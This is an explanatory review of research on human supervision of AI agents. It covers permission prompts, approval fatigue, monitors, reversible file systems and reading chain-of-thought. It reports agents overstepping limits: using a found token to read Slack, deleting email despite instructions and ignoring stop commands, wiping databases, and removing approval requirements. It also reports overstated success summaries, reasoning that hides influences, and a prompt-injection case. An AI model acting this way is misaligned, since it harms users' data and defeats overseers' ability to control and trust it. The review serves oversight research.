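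These figures describe failures that people chose to publish, so the reports are better evidence of how approvals fail than of how often they fail. The study had no comparison group of sessions that ended well, so it can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work, so some classifications may be debatable.

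Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If nearly every command is safe, a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they engage more with plans than with commands, but a rejection may just mean that the user prefers a different approach.

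Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on a coding task. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
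| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which a person scrutinizes requests less as they answer many similar ones.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The announcement also gives no figure for how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test. But the gap is so large that these problems probably do not explain all of it.

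Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and tasks, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Refusals can be as hard to interpret as approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that agents distinguish between a user rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a file with one command might delete it with another. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired of answering.

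### What experienced users do

Anthropic has also studied how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Blockchain News reports these figures:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

The figure of over 40% applies to users who have reached 750 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent works.

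That could be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't show that it is safer. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. And stepping in at the right moment depends on monitoring, which people do badly when failures are rare.

### Limits set before the run

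If people can't check every action, they could decide in advance what the agent may do. Baum and colleagues propose that the user write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask for help. After each run, the user reviews what happened and revises the rules. In Sheridan's five stages, this moves the user's effort from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning.

One example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. She could let it decline routine invitations, forbid it to discuss unpublished work, and require it to forward her any message from a journalist. The example comes from a philosophical argument that includes no experiment and assumes people will write rules specific enough to determine what the agent does.

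Yan tested that assumption with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. The study compared three ways of granting permission:

- One group approved or refused every action.
- Another had an AI model review the actions first. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
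- The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
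| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to them during the day. Only 26 settled a decision in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

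After adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from automated review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Late in recruitment, Yan added participants only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the randomization, but the original random sample gave similar results.

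It isn't clear why people with their own rules approved more. They may have felt the rules already protected them. They also saw only some of the prompts, because anyone who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it. This could raise the approval rate for the remaining prompts, but it can't explain why more overreach went ahead overall.

An agent can also overreach without causing harm. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 people in the rule-writing group who saw that prompt approved it. They may have welcomed the help. It is harder to see why 17 of 23 let the agent read private messages that no task required, although nobody's real data was at stake.

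Part of the problem was that the categories were too broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. A narrower rule, such as a price limit or a list of approved recipients, might settle more decisions in advance. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, even though every private-data action in the simulation was overreach. They couldn't have known beforehand that "never" would have blocked nothing they wanted.

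### Approval by consequence

An approval prompt could describe what an action will achieve as well as the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the prompt contains no sign of what went wrong several steps earlier.

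Their alternative shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows, linked to the recorded steps behind it. The person still has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
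|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the consequence statement, whose benefit is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favour, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

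Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand may read a consequence statement as carelessly as any other prompt. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals a day would also take nearly two hours, so this kind of prompt makes sense only for the few actions that matter most.

The software also has to work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When they used it to block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. As in Anthropic's experiment, blocking dangerous actions may offer more protection than helping a person to judge them.

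### Making actions reversible

Mistakes matter less if the user can undo them. Of the reported cases in Zhong and colleagues' study with a known outcome, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss.

The researchers therefore built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's edits and deletions separately from the real files but shows the agent the files as they would look with those changes applied. It saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and undo it. At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes together and decides whether to apply them.

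To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command also did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. In one of these, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and Claude took this to be part of publishing the program. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes.

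No user reviewed the changes, so the experiment shows that the damage was reversible, but not that a person would have spotted it. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, whereas a long session on a real project might change hundreds of files. Someone who has to review all of those at once could grow as careless as someone answering hundreds of prompts.

Reversible changes reduced the number of questions Claude Code asked. On 112 simple file tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. Codex also averaged 0.4, because it runs commands in a restricted environment and asks only when a command has to run outside it.

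Restoring files doesn't make a password or other private information secret again once a program has sent it to an attacker. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file. The prompt names the file rather than the command, so the user's answer applies however the agent tries to open it. YoloFS also can't undo sent emails or completed payments, so the user still needs a limit or a prompt that applies before the agent takes those actions.

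## Seeing what an AI agent is doing

A user has to notice an AI agent's mistake before they can stop the agent or undo its work. Pilots can catch an autopilot's mistakes using instruments that don't depend on it, such as an altimeter that works from air pressure. But much of what a user sees of an AI agent is text the agent wrote about itself.

### What the user can inspect

A coding agent typically leaves five kinds of evidence:

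| Evidence | What produces it | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The agent | The result, such as a working web page | How the agent got there, and any side effects |
| Action log | The software that runs the agent's tools | Each command and the reply it printed | Why the agent chose the command, and effects that the reply doesn't mention |
| File changes | A program that compares files before and after | Every line added, altered or deleted in the project | Files the agent only read, emails it sent, changes outside the project |
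| Summary | The model | The agent's account of its work | Anything the model omits or gets wrong |
| Written reasoning | The model | Text the model generates before it acts | Any processing the model didn't put into words |

The log and the file comparison are the most dependable because ordinary software produces them, so they don't rely on the model to report every command. But an agent with enough access could switch off or edit the log, so it should be stored somewhere the agent can't write to.

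A case in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, shows why a user may need more than one kind of evidence. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. In one, the user's request was to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking permission.

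A user who checked only the file changes would probably have missed this, because reading a token changes no files. The final output could still have explained the duplicates correctly. The log would contain the commands that opened the settings and contacted Slack, but the user would have to spot them among many routine ones.

A summary is much quicker to read than a log, but it can make the work look better than it is. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as examples of its models' most common, less serious misbehaviour. In the simulation, its monitor flagged minor misbehaviour of all kinds in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, an earlier model. These figures don't show how many summaries were false, but they are high enough that a user should check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the log.

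Even complete records may be too much to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce reasoning, tool calls and changes of plan faster than a person can review them. They cite research in which experienced developers coped by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### How far to rely on written reasoning

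By reading an agent's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, a user could spot a mistake before the agent makes it. But the model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with its choice, or decide without writing much.

OpenAI tested how much an observer can learn from Astra's reasoning. Astra performed a task, and then a second AI model answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to the task and asked the second model whether the hint had changed Astra's answer. The second model saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Its score depended on both detecting the behaviour it was asked about and avoiding false alarms.

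| What the second model saw | Its score on Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower in most comparisons, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower in most comparisons |

These results are for ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter, sometimes almost empty, reasoning that left out the evidence the second model needed. Wording also mattered. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction.

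In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra presented the conclusion as one it had reached independently. Its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An agent's final answer can therefore reveal more about what influenced it than its reasoning does.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but less likely to break safety and security restrictions. The simulation supports the second claim, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a monitor assigned those flags, so misbehaviour that it missed could explain part of the difference. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious from the actions alone, so missed misbehaviour is less of a worry for deleted databases than for subtle faults.

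Reasoning is still worth reading, because in the same tests, observers that saw it did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But an agent can mention a limit in its reasoning and still exceed it. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises and examined a set of runs in which it was especially likely to exceed the permitted scope. Astra considered that scope in its reasoning in every one of these runs, yet often exceeded it.

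Later models' reasoning may be harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers experts' concern about Astra's "looped" design, which runs information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI says it is looking into alternatives, including monitoring a model's internal activity directly.

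For now, a user can use the agent's reasoning to decide which parts of the log to check, but reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that the actions were harmless.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Park and colleagues studied how people use this evidence in practice. They watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers compared the diagrams with Sheridan's five stages and ended up with seven:

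| Sheridan's stage | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Plan | **Plan:** wrote down the goal, limits and approach, which also served as the agent's first instructions |
| Teach | **Teach:** sent follow-up instructions after finding a problem |
| Monitor | **Monitor:** followed the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as it worked |
| | **Wait:** did something else while the agent worked |
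| | **Review:** inspected the finished work |
| Intervene | **Manual fix:** corrected the work themselves |
| Learn | **Update assets:** recorded lessons in files that would guide the agent next time |

A developer can give a written plan directly to the agent, whereas a pilot who has decided on an altitude still has to enter it. One participant said "the planning itself was the teaching." Monitoring changes more, as some developers left the agent alone while they watched videos or started another task, and checked the result afterwards.

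The researchers then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit discussions containing 12,912 comments, all from a three-month period in 2026. In the first 30 discussions they marked 1,114 relevant passages. Of these, 366 concerned reviewing finished work and only 73 concerned monitoring an agent as it ran. People may have more to write about reviewing, so these counts don't measure how they spend their time. But the pattern fits the observations, and it means that people will find many mistakes only after the agent has acted.

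According to the discussions, developers continually had to keep the agent to what they wanted, get code that was well written as well as functional, and understand code they hadn't written. They responded by planning more carefully, having other agents check the work, and turning repeated corrections into permanent rules or automatic checks.

An automatic check can be more dependable than a written rule. A developer might put "run the tests after every edit" in a file for the agent to read, but the model may give that line less weight as a session gets longer. A hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, can run the tests after each edit and return any failure to the agent immediately.

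Using one agent to review another saves the developer reading, but the developer may then see only the reviewer's summary of work that the first agent has already summarized. Some developers used models from different companies, hoping they would have different blind spots.

Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what the participants drew. The researchers also chose the Reddit discussions with the most passages about supervision, so the sample over-represents people who think carefully about it. The study is good evidence of the work involved in supervising agents, but it didn't measure which practices catch the most mistakes.

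### Twelve kinds of failure

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They searched 3,754 records for those involving agents and checked each candidate against its news reports. They excluded cases where no real agent was involved, nothing went wrong, or the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people around it. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots.

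The researchers developed their categories from the incidents and revised them more than sixteen times. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In a low-autonomy case, the user took part in each thing the agent contributed. In a high-autonomy case, the agent led the work, and the user delegated, approved or observed. An incident could belong to several categories:

| When | Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
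|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear that it is an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | User can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | User can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices in time | 114 | 38 |
| | Someone notices, but has no time to act | 6 | 54 |
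| | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| | Nobody can repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| Over a longer period | Behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| | Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| | User becomes unhealthily dependent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failures occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected error was typically a false statement that someone later relied on, while at high autonomy the agent could take further actions based on the error before anyone saw it. In one incident, an agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault affected more than 170 apps.

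High-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents differed most clearly in whether people had time to act. In 22% of high-autonomy incidents, a person noticed the problem but had no chance to stop it, compared with about 1% of low-autonomy incidents. In both groups, agents went beyond what the user had delegated in about 38% of incidents.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating such differences as real-world rates, because the databases contain what journalists and others chose to report. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so some of the difference may come from comparing newer systems with older ones. The coding seems reliable, since two researchers independently classified 139 incidents and their agreement on the failure types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

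The study's main conclusion is that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on its model. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had been able to search but not pay, the same misunderstanding would have produced a list of prices. The conclusion is plausible, but the study compares different incidents. A proper test would give one model the same task under several setups.

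### The OpenClaw email deletion

The inbox case in Yan's paper on permission rules is one of the 695 incidents. The user was a director of alignment at Meta, whose job concerns making AI systems do what people intend. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through a person's own accounts. The deletion went through four steps:

| Step | What happened | What might have helped |
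|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She told the agent to confirm before acting | A rule outside the model that blocked deletion without approval |
| Action | The agent began deleting messages in bulk | Moving messages to a holding folder instead |
| Attempt to stop | She sent repeated stop commands, which had no effect | A button that ended the program directly |
| Recovery | She got to her computer and ended the program, but more than 200 emails were gone | A backup of the inbox |

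Wang and colleagues quote a user who noticed an AI agent deleting messages and wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She already knew what the agent was doing, so a clearer display of its current action would have added little. Seeing a list of the messages it was about to delete might have let her save them.

Her stop commands, like her original instruction, were only text that the model might not follow. Ending the program worked because it didn't depend on the agent's response, and a pilot's disconnect button is useful for the same reason.

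The case involved two of the three conditions that Woods and Sarter linked to automation surprises. The agent deleted those messages without being told to, and the user, despite her expertise in AI safety, was wrong about what would restrain it. One incident can't show how often experts make this mistake, but it suggests that general knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for knowing how a particular stop control works.

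Other agents have left people even less time to react. At PocketOS, a software company, a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed deleting production data. No display that relied on a person reacting could have reliably prevented the deletion. Someone would have had to discover or limit what the token allowed before the agent started.

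### Where the comparison with aviation holds

These incidents resemble the cockpit cases, but agents differ from autopilots in ways that affect which remedies will work:

| | Airliner autopilot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback | Pilots miss small mode labels | An agent tidying a desktop removed 15 years of family photos before the user could see which files it was deleting |
| Unrequested action | The autopilot changes mode by itself | An agent asked to find eggs buys them |
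| Wrong expectations | A pilot expects the aircraft to level off | A user expects "confirm before acting" to hold |
| List of modes | About 25, described in manuals | A few permission modes, but no complete list of what the agent might do in each |
| Stable behaviour | Engineers specify the response to each input | The same request can lead to different actions, and an update can change them |
| Training | Pilots train and qualify on the aircraft type | Often none |
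| Going back | The crew can't return to an earlier point in the flight | The user can often restore files and run the task again |

The first three rows support borrowing some ideas from aviation. A display of what the agent will do next would help for the same reason that a display of an aircraft's predicted path does. Designers can also put the stop control where it will still work when the agent doesn't respond.

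Heymann and Degani's check could suit the software that enforces an agent's permissions, though not the language model itself. An analyst could list that software's states, such as "ask before deleting" and "delete freely", and check that the display always shows which one is in effect.

This would be useful because an agent can change permissions as part of its work. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, the user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra allowed the helper to take every available action in the connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. A user who had never changed that setting could easily assume that the helper would still ask for approval.

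Training is harder to transfer from aviation to AI agents, because a pilot can practise a known set of failures, while an agent's habits may change with the next model. It probably makes more sense to teach users how to limit, stop and restore an agent than how to predict everything it might do. Bainbridge's warning about reliable automation still applies, because someone who has rarely needed the stop control may not know where it is.

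The last row favours agents, at least for changes that a system like YoloFS can undo.

### Translating between human and machine concepts

Some researchers think that the mismatch between people's concepts and a machine's is the central problem of alignment. Their argument has four steps:

1. With enough data and computing power, a machine could predict the world using far more detailed variables than people use.
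2. People describe what they want with broad concepts such as "tree" or "important email", which may not correspond to anything in the machine's description.
3. Something therefore has to translate what people want into terms that the machine can act on.
4. The machine could learn to translate, but first somebody has to convey what counts as a good translation, and that instruction also needs translating.

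Training an agent with examples and rewards doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent rewarded for good work may instead learn to produce work that looks good to the person rewarding it. Work that looks good usually is good, so the difference may not show until an unusual case comes up.

One objection is that a capable system would understand human concepts, so people could just tell it what they want. Today's language models strongly support this objection. A user can ask one to find old newsletters without defining "newsletter", because the model has learned the concept from human writing. This weakens the argument's second step, at least for ordinary requests.

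However, a machine can understand an instruction and still not follow it, so telling it what to do isn't enough. "Confirm before acting" contains no difficult concept, yet the agent deleted the emails. Defenders of the translation argument can accept that a machine has learned what people mean and still ask how to make it act on that meaning rather than something close to it.

Another reply is that translation needn't be perfect if people can stop the machine and undo its work. Users could start with tasks that are easy to check, correct the mistakes and gradually delegate more. The objection is that the mistakes that remain would be rare but possibly the most serious. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 tasks. Someone who checks 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a company that runs a million tasks should expect about 100 such errors.

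Much of the disagreement is about whether people could survive and correct those errors. Gradual improvement seems a good plan for edits to a copy of a project, but it is a worse plan for irreversible actions that take effect before anyone can check them. Some of these researchers expect very capable systems to take many such actions.

The argument describes a real difficulty, but it is harder to show from current agents' failures that this difficulty is the central one. The PocketOS token would have been dangerous even if the agent had understood its instructions perfectly. Translation is also needed from the machine to the person. Astra's written reasoning is in ordinary English, yet readers can learn less from it than from its predecessor's.

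### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some AI systems to have a human overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it would not normally apply to an agent that tidies someone's inbox. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act's requirements, overseers must be able to:

- watch for anomalies and interpret the system's outputs;
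- stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much;
- intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

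A person appointed to oversee an AI agent may still be unable to do so. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly finds and corrects them afterwards or sets policy. Someone who receives a weekly report can provide oversight, but can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. To prevent it, the company needs a control that acts beforehand, such as an access token that doesn't permit deletion.

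Overseers also need to understand the system well enough to recognize a failure. Manheim and Homewood compare the tools for this to a car's speedometer, which gives a driver a more accurate idea of speed than looking out of the window. An overseer who gets only an agent's summary lacks such a tool. Manheim and Homewood argue that a person who just approves decisions the system has already made provides only a veneer of oversight. They also criticize the Act for assuming that oversight works and not clearly defining what it requires, which leaves standards bodies to settle the details.

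An approval rule can fail even when the people responsible for it are competent. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug using access inherited from an engineer. Changes to the live system normally needed two people's approval, but that access let the agent bypass the rule. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted and recreated the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

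Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses and displays that help overseers catch up on what an agent has done. They want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognize fatigue and make sure they keep practicing their professional skills. The proposals draw on earlier automation research, but the paper doesn't test whether they improve the supervision of agents. Pauses would also use up some of the time that agents save, so companies will have a reason to keep them short.
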